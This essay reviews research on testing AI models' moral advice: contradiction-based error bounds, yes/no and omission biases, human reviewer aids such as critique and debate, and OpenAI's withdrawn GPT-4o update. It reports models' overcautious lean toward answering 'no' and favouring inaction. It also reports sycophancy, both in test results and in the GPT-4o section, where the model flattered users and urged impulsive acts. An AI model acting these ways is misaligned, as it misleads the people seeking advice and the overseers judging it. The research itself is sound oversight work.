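Suppose testers ask a model about many pairs of questions, the same verdict is right for both versions in each pair, and the verdicts clash in a share f of the pairs. Each clashing pair contains at least one wrong answer out of two, so

error rate ≥ f / 2.

For yes-or-no verdicts we can say more. A clashing pair then contains exactly one wrong answer, while a pair that agrees contains either none or two. If c is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong,

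error rate = f / 2 + c.

A model with a flip rate of 20 per cent is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, and could be wrong as much as 90 per cent. The check gives a minimum error rate but very little information about how far above it the true rate is.

Testers should use the full flip rate in this calculation, without subtracting run-to-run variation, because a model that contradicts itself by chance has still given someone a wrong answer. Subtracting it matters when they want to know whether the change in wording caused the error. The calculation also assumes a single standard for which verdict is right, but it works with any such standard, so people who disagree about the father can accept the result.

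The lower bound these checks put on a model's errors depends on which changes testers try. If a model's answers rarely flip, that may only mean testers haven't yet tried the changes that would alter them. Fluri and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

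### Answering "no" to both questions

Imagine the daughter asks, "Should I move my father into a care home?" The chatbot says no, because a confused man does best among familiar things. Then she asks, "Should I keep my father at home?" It says no again, because he has left the stove on twice and she is exhausted. If moving him and keeping him at home are the only options, one of these answers must be wrong.

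Asking both questions also helps to identify the fault.

| What the model favors | "Should I move him?" | "Should I keep him at home?" |
|---|---|---|
| Moving him | Yes | No |
| Leaving things as they are | No | Yes |
| The answer "no" | No | No |
| The answer "yes" | Yes | Yes |

A tester who asked only the first question could not tell whether a model favors leaving things as they are or favors the word "no". The questions need careful wording. If the daughter could hire a night carer and move in with her father instead, "no" might be the right answer to both. A model could also answer "no" to both "Would it be wrong to move him?" and "Would it be wrong to keep him at home?" without contradicting itself, because both choices may be acceptable.

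*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on such questions. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice changed with the wording, while people showed no such bias. The same pattern appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. If each dilemma had one right choice, the model with the largest gap would have been wrong in at least 17 per cent of its answers.

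The models also had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a tendency to endorse inaction over action. In questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required them to act, and 99.25 per cent of the time when it only required them to leave things as they were. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

Whether omission bias is an error is itself a moral question. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model that shared their view would rightly favor inaction in some dilemmas. But this view doesn't justify all of the bias that Cheung and colleagues found. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

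Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 trained for chat had them, but the version with only pretraining did not. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases. In preference training, for example, a rater compares two answers to the same question. She doesn't see the model's answer to the reversed question alongside them, so she may approve "no" to both versions for good reasons.

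*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the lean towards "no" also appears outside moral questions. Newer models still show it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, more than 1.3 million times in all. A model that often answers "no" might favor the word itself, the option printed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. To tell these explanations apart, Huang swapped the printed order and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

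Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest overall bias, at −0.91 on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible bias towards "no". The word "no" accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", the model showed no detectable preference for rejecting proposals. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning would have passed an ordinary check, because its overall bias was only −0.08. But with neutral labels, it favored the affirmative answer by 0.42. A bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled this out in the ordinary check.

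Bare yes-or-no answers can therefore exaggerate some faults and hide others. Huang found it better to let a model state its decision in its own words and have another model record it. Two recording models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers. The decisions also correlated with the tested models' numerical ratings of each option, with a median correlation of 0.87. This method is also closer to what ordinary users see, because they get their advice in prose.

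### Rewording, viewpoint and format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used more dilemmas than any of the other studies, taking 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" They made small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence. They also changed the viewpoint by retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Four models then judged who was at fault, and the table shows how often their verdicts changed.

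| Model | Same text, three runs | Small edits | Change of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits changed verdicts no more than chance did, but their baseline for chance is too high. The first column, which gives that baseline, counts a dilemma if any of three runs differed, whereas the other columns compare a single new verdict with the most common of the three. This is why DeepSeek's verdicts seem to have changed less after an edit than with no edit at all. Small edits may therefore have had a slight effect, as the figures for GPT-4.1 suggest.

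The effect of viewpoint is much too large for this to explain, since 16 points remain after subtracting even the generous baseline. If the viewpoint makes no moral difference, the models were wrong in at least 12 per cent of these verdicts. Across all the changes to the text, 58 per cent of flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator, so many of them would have mattered to the person asking.

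The verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5 per cent. In a sample of 1,200 texts, most of them edited, the structured ways of asking gave matching verdicts only 67.6 per cent of the time.

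These last figures probably exaggerate the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the 1,200 texts so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed only the other person. Those verdicts were the most stable, so agreement would probably have been higher with the ordinary mix of posts.

When the researchers gave models a post without instructions, the models replied with ordinary advice, and the share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. Another 21 per cent gave no verdict. People had trouble sorting such replies into five verdicts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. A developer who tested a model only by requiring a verdict could conclude that it readily criticizes users, even if it seldom does so in conversation.

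Simply rewording a scenario now seems to change few verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five newer models ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the pairs, with reasoning on or off. With only ten pairs, any one model's true rate of changed verdicts could easily be 20 per cent or more.

Older models could change their verdicts after trivial changes to the prompt. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked models what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one group or another. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 19.8 per cent of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models they tested this way. Swapping the two options' labels changed 36.7 per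 cent. Only 12.6 per cent of its answers stayed the same across all 16 forms of the prompt. That figure is low partly because there were so many forms. If each of the 15 alternatives independently changed 20 per cent of the answers, only about 4 per cent would stay the same in all of them.

Oh and Demberg also showed how a preference for a label can look like a moral value. In an earlier researcher's data, the option labeled "Case 1" spared pets about three times as often as it spared people. Llama 2 usually chose "Case 1", so it appeared to value pets above people. Training the model to value people more would not have corrected this, because the fault was in how it chose between labels.

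The models gave far more consistent answers when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found that flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases, particularly those in which the model had originally blamed no one. If both verdicts are acceptable, as they may be in a close case, the assumption behind the f / 2 floor fails. The model may still have misled someone if it presented either verdict as clearly right.

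### Contradictions found by translating answers into logic

Two answers can reach the same verdict and still contradict each other in their reasons. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) looked for such contradictions using modal logic, a formal language that can express what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The researchers wrote four scenarios and asked about each in nine ways, three appealing to moral rules, three to consequences and three to character. Three fairly small models answered all 36 prompts. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, and the researchers compared answers within the same scenario and moral theory.

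In a scenario about a library with a limited budget, a model treated sharing money evenly among the branches as an obligation in one answer, but in another it allowed that favoring the busiest branches might be justified. If even sharing is obligatory, favoring some branches is forbidden, so the two answers conflict. The translation exposes this conflict, which a reader could miss in two pages of balanced prose.

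Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. That figure comes from one scenario under one theory, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all 108 pairs in their tables, 19 conflicted, or about 18 per cent.

Some of those conflicts are also doubtful. In the scenario behind the 78 per cent, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the shops. According to one answer, whether this was right depended on motives and consequences. According to another, it depended on weighing honesty against protecting her from harm. The researchers translated both into logic and concluded that they did not fully align, but a person could easily believe both. Translating answers into logic makes a contradiction precise only if the translation captures what the answers meant.

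The prompts also differed in substance. One argued that lying to the mother breaks a universal duty to tell the truth, and another argued that telling her the truth neglects a duty to protect her. A model that gives each argument some weight may be too easily led, or it may be responding to new arguments as a reasonable person would.

### Changes that carry moral information

A change that looks irrelevant can give a model a reason to change its verdict. In one post that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him, and one called him paternalistic.

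The events are the same in both versions, but the new sentence shows that the man is sure he did nothing wrong, even after hearing that he upset his girlfriend. Concluding from this that he is a domineering partner would be a guess, though not an absurd one. The researchers accept that such cues mix moral evidence with rhetoric, so they don't count every resulting change in judgment as an error.

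Viewpoint may also carry information. People who describe their own quarrels choose what to confess and what to leave out, and readers reasonably allow for this. A third-person narrator seems more neutral, so the same facts may deserve more trust. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, but the edits could still have removed clues about how far to believe the narrator. The 12 per cent floor therefore depends on the judgment that viewpoint doesn't matter.

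This judgment matters for Madur's scenarios, some of which came in three versions that differed in a detail about a person, such as race, religion, age or criminal history. Almost everyone would call it an error if a verdict about who gets a job changed with the applicant's race, but whether it should change with the applicant's criminal record depends on the job and the crime. Counting both kinds of change in one inconsistency rate would hide this difference.

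### Consistent but wrong

A model passes every check if it gets both versions of each question wrong in the same way. In that case, f is 0 and c is 1 in the formula above.

Training models to be consistent might make this more likely. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue better about moral dilemmas, hoping it would then judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the eight arguments from each perspective in pairs and was trained to write more like the ones it had preferred.

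| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Took the narrator's side in both versions of a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the way the user framed a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's answers became much more consistent when the options were reordered, but it was about as sycophantic as before and slightly worse at fables. It had largely learned a way of writing. Of the language features the researchers measured, the reward most favored words such as "must" and "should", and the model began using them much more. It also used "may" and "might" more often, so it had not simply become dogmatic. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would hide the risk in such a model, which sounds decisive and gives stable verdicts while relying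 on whatever premises the user supplies.

The study used one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Two other versions, trained in slightly different ways, showed the same split between consistency and judgment. The fable test is easy to score because each story has an official moral, but choosing that moral depends partly on reading comprehension. The three-point drop is better evidence that training didn't improve moral judgment than that it made it worse.

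Improving one kind of consistency may not improve the others. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, swapping the options changed its verdicts in only 2.1 per cent of pairs, and its sycophancy fell to 26.8 per cent. But it then accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of posts. In a study of forecasts, Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but large discrepancies between reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

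### Deciding which verdict is wrong

People using this method have to make two moral judgments. They must decide which changes are irrelevant and, when two verdicts clash, which one to correct. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that anyone who removes biases from a model must first choose which ones it should keep.

Consistency checks could still make reviewers' work easier. If one chatbot answer in 20 reaches a wrong verdict, a reviewer who reads a random sample will mostly see sound verdicts and may stop looking carefully. If she instead reads two contradictory yes-or-no answers to the same question, she knows that one is wrong. The sounder answer may also mention something the other leaves out. Suppose the chatbot tells a neighbor who describes the father's situation that he should be asked first, but tells the daughter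 to go ahead and move him. A reviewer who saw only the answer to the daughter might never think of the father's wishes, but she could hardly miss them if she saw both answers.

The reviewer might still choose the wrong verdict, perhaps because the daughter's answer is warmer or recommends what she would have done. Suppose a model's verdicts contradict each other in 20 pairs out of 100 and are right in the other 80, so 10 per cent of its 200 answers are wrong. Reviewers choose one verdict for each contradictory pair, and the model learns to give that verdict for both versions.

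| Clashing pairs in which reviewers choose correctly | Flip rate afterwards | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 14% |

The flip rate falls to zero in every row, so a developer who watched only that number could not tell whether the reviewers had corrected the model's errors or added to them.

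## Tests of expertise, training and AI assistance for reviewers

When a model contradicts itself, someone still has to decide which verdict is sounder. To improve these decisions, a developer could hire moral philosophers as reviewers, train its existing reviewers, or give them another AI that looks for faults. Most research on philosophers measured how stable their moral verdicts were, not how many errors they caught. Most research on AI assistance measured people's accuracy, but on factual questions.

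### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. One pair was the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem. People tend to condemn pushing the stranger off the bridge whichever version they read first. They tend to approve of using the switch if they read that version first, but judge it almost as harshly as the push if they read the bridge version first. The order affected all three groups about equally.

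The order of the scenarios also affected which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than using the switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read the switch version first, and 46 per cent if they had read the bridge version first. When the order of a second pair of scenarios favoured the same response, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. He suggests that philosophers' skill lies partly in finding principles to justify judgments that they reach for the same reasons as everyone else. A reviewer with that skill might make a bad AI argument seem sound by thinking of a principle that supports it.

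The effect on principles is doubtful because it did not reappear in a larger study, although the effects on verdicts did. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Across both groups, 24 per cent gave pushing and switching the same moral rating when switching came first, and 45 per cent did when it came second.

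The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disease or a nuclear accident and chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, but only 32 per cent did when the options described how many would be saved. For other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had settled opinions about them, were not affected any less.

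Some of the wording's effect might be reasonable. If "200 people will be saved" means "at least 200", the certain option is better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have mattered just as much in the second scenario each person read, but its effect was weaker there.

Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later preregistered study of five framing effects. The effects were somewhat smaller for moral philosophers than for lay people, but the difference could be due to chance. In one scenario, whether an action was described as saving five swimmers or as killing a fisherman had a statistically significant effect only on lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann take this as a real advantage for philosophers, but a significant result in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ.

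Developers can make order effects roughly cancel out, without hiring anyone, by showing answers to different reviewers in different orders. Varying the order doesn't remove framing effects, because the AI has already chosen the words that every reviewer reads. If a chatbot describes care homes by the accidents they prevent, a panel of ethicists would probably be swayed in the same direction as any other panel.

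Philosophers may still be good at finding faults in arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. A philosopher could quickly notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, even if her own verdicts are as easy to sway as anyone's. To find out whether philosophers are better reviewers, researchers would have to give them and lay people the same flawed answers to review.

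### Picking out what matters

A reviewer can notice an omission only if they know which features of a situation matter. *Discerning What Matters* tested this skill and four others: weighing the features, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion and saying what further information would help. Six language models and a group of lay people wrote analyses of moral scenarios, and about 590 other people compared the analyses in pairs. In the first experiment, which used 12 scenarios from published research, four of the six models were better than the lay people at identifying what mattered.

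Published scenarios make it easier to identify what matters, because their writers have already removed most of the irrelevant details. They may also have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection that kept irrelevant details, and they removed morally loaded words. Three models now did worse than the lay people at identifying the important features. The scores use the same formula as a reward model, so they can be converted into the chance that one answer beats another. On this skill, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the lay answer fell from about 53 per cent in the first experiment to about 41 per cent in the second.

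The researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers. This put the models at a disadvantage in both experiments, so it doesn't explain the change. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may do better. The more lasting lesson is that a tidy test scenario makes a case much easier to judge, and the daughter's message to the chatbot was probably not tidy.

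Twelve professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and readers rated their analyses no better than the lay people's on any of the five skills. The comparison is a little unfair to the philosophers because, for each scenario, it used the best of three answers from philosophers but the best of about five from lay people. The readers who chose the best answers were also lay people, so they might have given a philosopher no credit for seeing something that most people miss.

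### Moral exercises

Crafa and Scantamburlo tried to improve overseers' moral judgment with what they call moral exercises. Participants considered a proposed AI tool, such as a chatbot that tutors students, and each wrote a recommendation for reducing its risks. They then took turns reading their recommendations aloud, without comment, while the others wrote down what they heard. Finally, each person chose someone else's recommendation that seemed especially relevant.

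Three pilot studies tested the exercise, with 13 employees of an Italian company, 20 people at a workshop on AI ethics and 15 students. The employees spent four hours on it, including a group discussion that the other two pilots left out. They rated the exercise 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness.

These ratings show that people liked the exercise. The pilots had no comparison groups, and nobody tested whether participants noticed more moral errors afterwards. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the effect on people is hard to measure, and they doubt that moral decisions can be sorted into correct and incorrect ones. Researchers could avoid much of that problem by planting omissions in answers and having people review them before and after the exercise, while a second group does the same reviews without the exercise.

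Hearing other people's concerns could plausibly help reviewers notice considerations they would otherwise miss. But groups can drop unusual concerns. One student working alone would have put sustainability first, whereas the group settled on shared worries such as data privacy.

Training would probably work better if it showed reviewers which faults they had missed, since people in experiments by Jones and colleagues learned to discount a bad adviser only when they found out the right answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also suggest that feedback is a more promising remedy than expertise or reflection.

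### Stopping to think and deciding first

A simpler idea is to make reviewers slow down. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two trolley actions the same (39 per cent, against 54 per cent of the others). But the order and wording of the scenarios affected both groups equally.

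Developers could also ask reviewers to record their own verdict before they read the AI's. No published trial seems to have compared reviewers who do this with reviewers who don't on moral questions. Several experiments had everyone decide first, and their results are discouraging. In one, by Tamura and colleagues, about a third of participants reversed their trolley-problem judgments after reading an AI's objection.

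In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, questioned an AI adviser, then judged again. When people had been right and the adviser argued that they were wrong, only 49 per cent were still right at the end. Giving their own judgement first might have made them harder to persuade, but many were persuaded anyway.

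Writing down a verdict before reading an answer would do little to help a reviewer notice an omission. A reviewer who writes "move him" before reading the care-home answer will find that it agrees with her. If she instead lists what a good answer should consider, she can check the answer against her list.

### Critique

In the simplest form of AI assistance, one model answers a question, a second model writes a criticism of the answer, and a person decides whether the criticism is fair. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticize summaries of stories and articles. People who saw these criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who worked alone. They also found the intended flaw 50 per cent more often in summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

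In one of the paper's examples, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. Critique is especially promising for omissions like this, because it puts what is missing into a sentence that a person can read. The daughter may never think to ask what her father wants, but if a critic writes "This answer never asks what he wants", she can see immediately that it's true and probably that it matters.

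However, the critic has to find the fault first, and the AI checkers that Park and colleagues tested missed many omissions unless they were told what to look for. Saunders and colleagues' critics could compare a summary with the original text, but moral advice has no original text to compare it with. The criticisms may also have led people to raise more false alarms.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognize a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the gap between their ability to detect flaws and their ability to explain them did not clearly narrow. A developer might therefore tell reviewers when a model rates an answer as flawed, even if the model can't explain the flaw.

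### Debate

A critic may be wrong, so another AI could argue back. Debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, usually works as follows.

1. Two copies of a model each receive one of two possible answers to defend.
2. Both write an argument at the same time. They then read each other's arguments and reply, usually for three rounds.
3. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks an answer.

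The hope behind having AIs debate each other is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not see. The debaters could quote from the stories, and a program marked which quotations were accurate. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 78 per cent after questioning a single AI adviser and 60 per cent with no help. In tests with AI judges, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, but making both debaters more persuasive raised it.

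Those conditions were favorable because each question had a clear answer in the text and the judge could trust the quotations. A program can't confirm a moral judgment, such as the judgment that a father's wishes outweigh his safety.

The benefit was smaller on contested facts. Rahman and colleagues recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and skeptical views of COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while accuracy barely changed with a single adviser, going from 61 to 60 per cent. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and skeptical participants, but among skeptics its advantage over the single adviser could be due to chance.

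In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the debaters. People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate, but they were choosing between two statements, so 58 per cent is not far above guessing. A single adviser again made no clear difference. When AI models judged the debates instead, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that fall could be due to chance. A developer can't assume that what helps a human judge will also help an AI one.

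### One good adviser or two opposed ones

These comparisons are hard on the single adviser, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A real assistant would usually do better than that. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much better it would need to be. When the adviser argued for the truth, the judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent. When it argued for a falsehood, their accuracy fell from 61 to 37 per cent. If an adviser is right a share q of the time, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy in per cent will be

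84q + 37(1 − q).

When q is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70 per cent that people achieved with debate. So for everyday mistakes, one fairly reliable assistant may be better than two that argue opposite sides.

However, the assistant may share the errors that matter most for correcting a model's values. Saunders and colleagues trained each model both to write summaries and to criticize them, so that the critic would know whatever the writer knew. But such a critic probably also has the writer's blind spots, such as overlooking absent relatives. On those questions q could be close to 0, in which case people would do worse with the assistant than without it.

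### Whether opposed assistants expose a shared fault

Debate might help even when both assistants have the same blind spot. A debater told to argue for keeping the father at home could mention his wishes to support that side, even if it would normally give them no weight. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that models can raise many moral considerations that they leave out unless prompted, and assigning a model to argue the opposing side could bring these out.

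Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. Before the debates, they repeated and reworded each question and recorded which side each model consistently took. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they already favored. On factual questions, this should make the true answer more persuasive, as long as the models are well informed. But if a model's moral views are mistaken, the same tendency makes the mistaken side more persuasive.

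This was apparently not because the models wrote poor arguments for the other side. When a second AI judge compared arguments by the same model, it rated those against that model's own view more highly, especially for clarity and relevance. The experiment had no human judges and no answer key, so it can't show whether debate leads people to better moral verdicts. Models that could choose a side tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favor, and the second speaker had an advantage. Developers can avoid both problems by assigning the sides and having the debaters write simultaneously.

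Debaters may also win by persuading judges rather than informing them. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had less of an advantage over false ones when an AI argued for them than when a person did, and suggest that the advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate was the most successful at a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but all four became less successful as the AI grew stronger.

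More judges can help, depending on how they combine their views. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of people from 46 to 65 per cent. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened in diverse panels. Developers who hope that one perceptive reviewer will notice what the rest have missed should therefore record each person's judgment before the group talks.

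Two debaters can still leave out a point that helps neither of them, such as the night carer's low wage. It might be better to have them debate whether the answer contains a serious moral fault, which none of these experiments tested. One debater would then gain by finding any fault, and the other by showing that it isn't one.

### Models trained to diagnose moral errors

Developers could also train an assistant specifically to find moral errors. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do this, using two procedures. In the short one, the model checks a reply for openly offensive words. The long one is for replies whose faults are only implied. The model identifies the actions the reply mentions or implies, their consequences and the moral values at stake, and judges whether the reply is acceptable.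 The model then revises the reply to remove the problem.

The researchers tested the two procedures together on harmful replies that users had tricked other models into giving, such as an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The trained models repaired 90 to 94 per cent of these, compared with 51 to 60 per cent when the researchers simply asked the models to revise them. Diagnoses from the long procedure also helped three models without this training. These models corrected 89 to 90 per cent of answers that relied on gender stereotypes when given a diagnosis, compared with 62 or 63 per cent when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead.

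An answer about stereotypes counted as corrected if it declined to guess, for example by saying there wasn't enough information to know who was good at math. A diagnosis that only made models more cautious would therefore have scored well. Chen and colleagues also say the long procedure worked best when the trained models corrected stereotypes themselves, but in their figures the short one did best.

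Insults, stereotypes and dangerous instructions are moral errors, but most are easier to recognize than the fault in the care-home answer. Asking about consequences might lead a model to consider how the father would feel about losing his home, but the model could just as easily consider only his safety. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the diagnoses help human reviewers. Researchers could do so by having two groups review the same set of sound and flawed answers, giving the diagnoses to only one group, and comparing the groups' d′.

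None of the studies in the table measured whether an aid helps people find moral errors in AI answers.

| Aid | Evidence | Size of effect | Tested on moral errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in philosophy | Schwitzgebel and Cushman; Horvath and Wiegmann | No clear reduction in order or framing effects | No, only on the stability of moral verdicts |
| Expertise in philosophy | *Discerning What Matters* | No detectable advantage over selected lay answers | No, participants wrote analyses and did not review any |
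| Instructions to reflect, with a 15-second delay | Schwitzgebel and Cushman | No reduction in order or framing effects | No, only on the stability of moral verdicts |
| Moral exercises | Crafa and Scantamburlo | Not measured | No |
| Deciding before reading the AI's view | Rahman and colleagues | Not measured, but half of those who were right gave in to a wrong adviser | No, factual claims |
| AI critique | Saunders and colleagues | About 50% more flaws found | No, summaries |
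| AI debate, with a hidden text | Khan and colleagues | 88% accuracy, against 60% unaided | No, reading comprehension |
| AI debate on contested claims | Rahman and colleagues | Accuracy up from 63% to 70% | No, factual claims |
| AI debate on unfamiliar science | Carro and colleagues | Accuracy up from 41% to 58% | No, factual claims |
| AI trained to diagnose moral errors | Chen and colleagues | 90–94% of harmful replies repaired, against 51–60% | Yes, but without human reviewers |

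## Evidence from AI systems in use

Most participants in the experiments so far judged invented cases for small payments. People who use an AI system for real decisions have more reason to care whether its advice is good, and developers have money and reputations at stake when they decide whether to act on a warning. Researchers can study how these incentives affect correction by observing real use. They can see who objected to an answer, but without a list of the errors they can't tell who missed one, so they can't calculate a detection rate.

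### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A model that encourages angry people whatever they plan to do will sometimes encourage them to do wrong.

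OpenAI had made several training changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they can favor agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed.

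Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

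Accounts differ on how clear the staff's warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four employees said users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder reports that management approved the release to prioritize engagement metrics.

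On both accounts, some people noticed that something was wrong, so the first step of the correction channel worked. If OpenAI's account is right, the second step worked only in part, because "it feels off" does not identify the fault and is hard to weigh against favorable statistics. If the reporters are right, staff identified and reported the fault, and the failure came entirely at the last step, when managers decided what to do. Either way, the people who could have stopped the release went ahead knowing that some of their own experts had doubts.

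*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes that overseers are effective only if they have enough causal power over the system, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions and fitting intentions. The testers apparently lacked enough causal power. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

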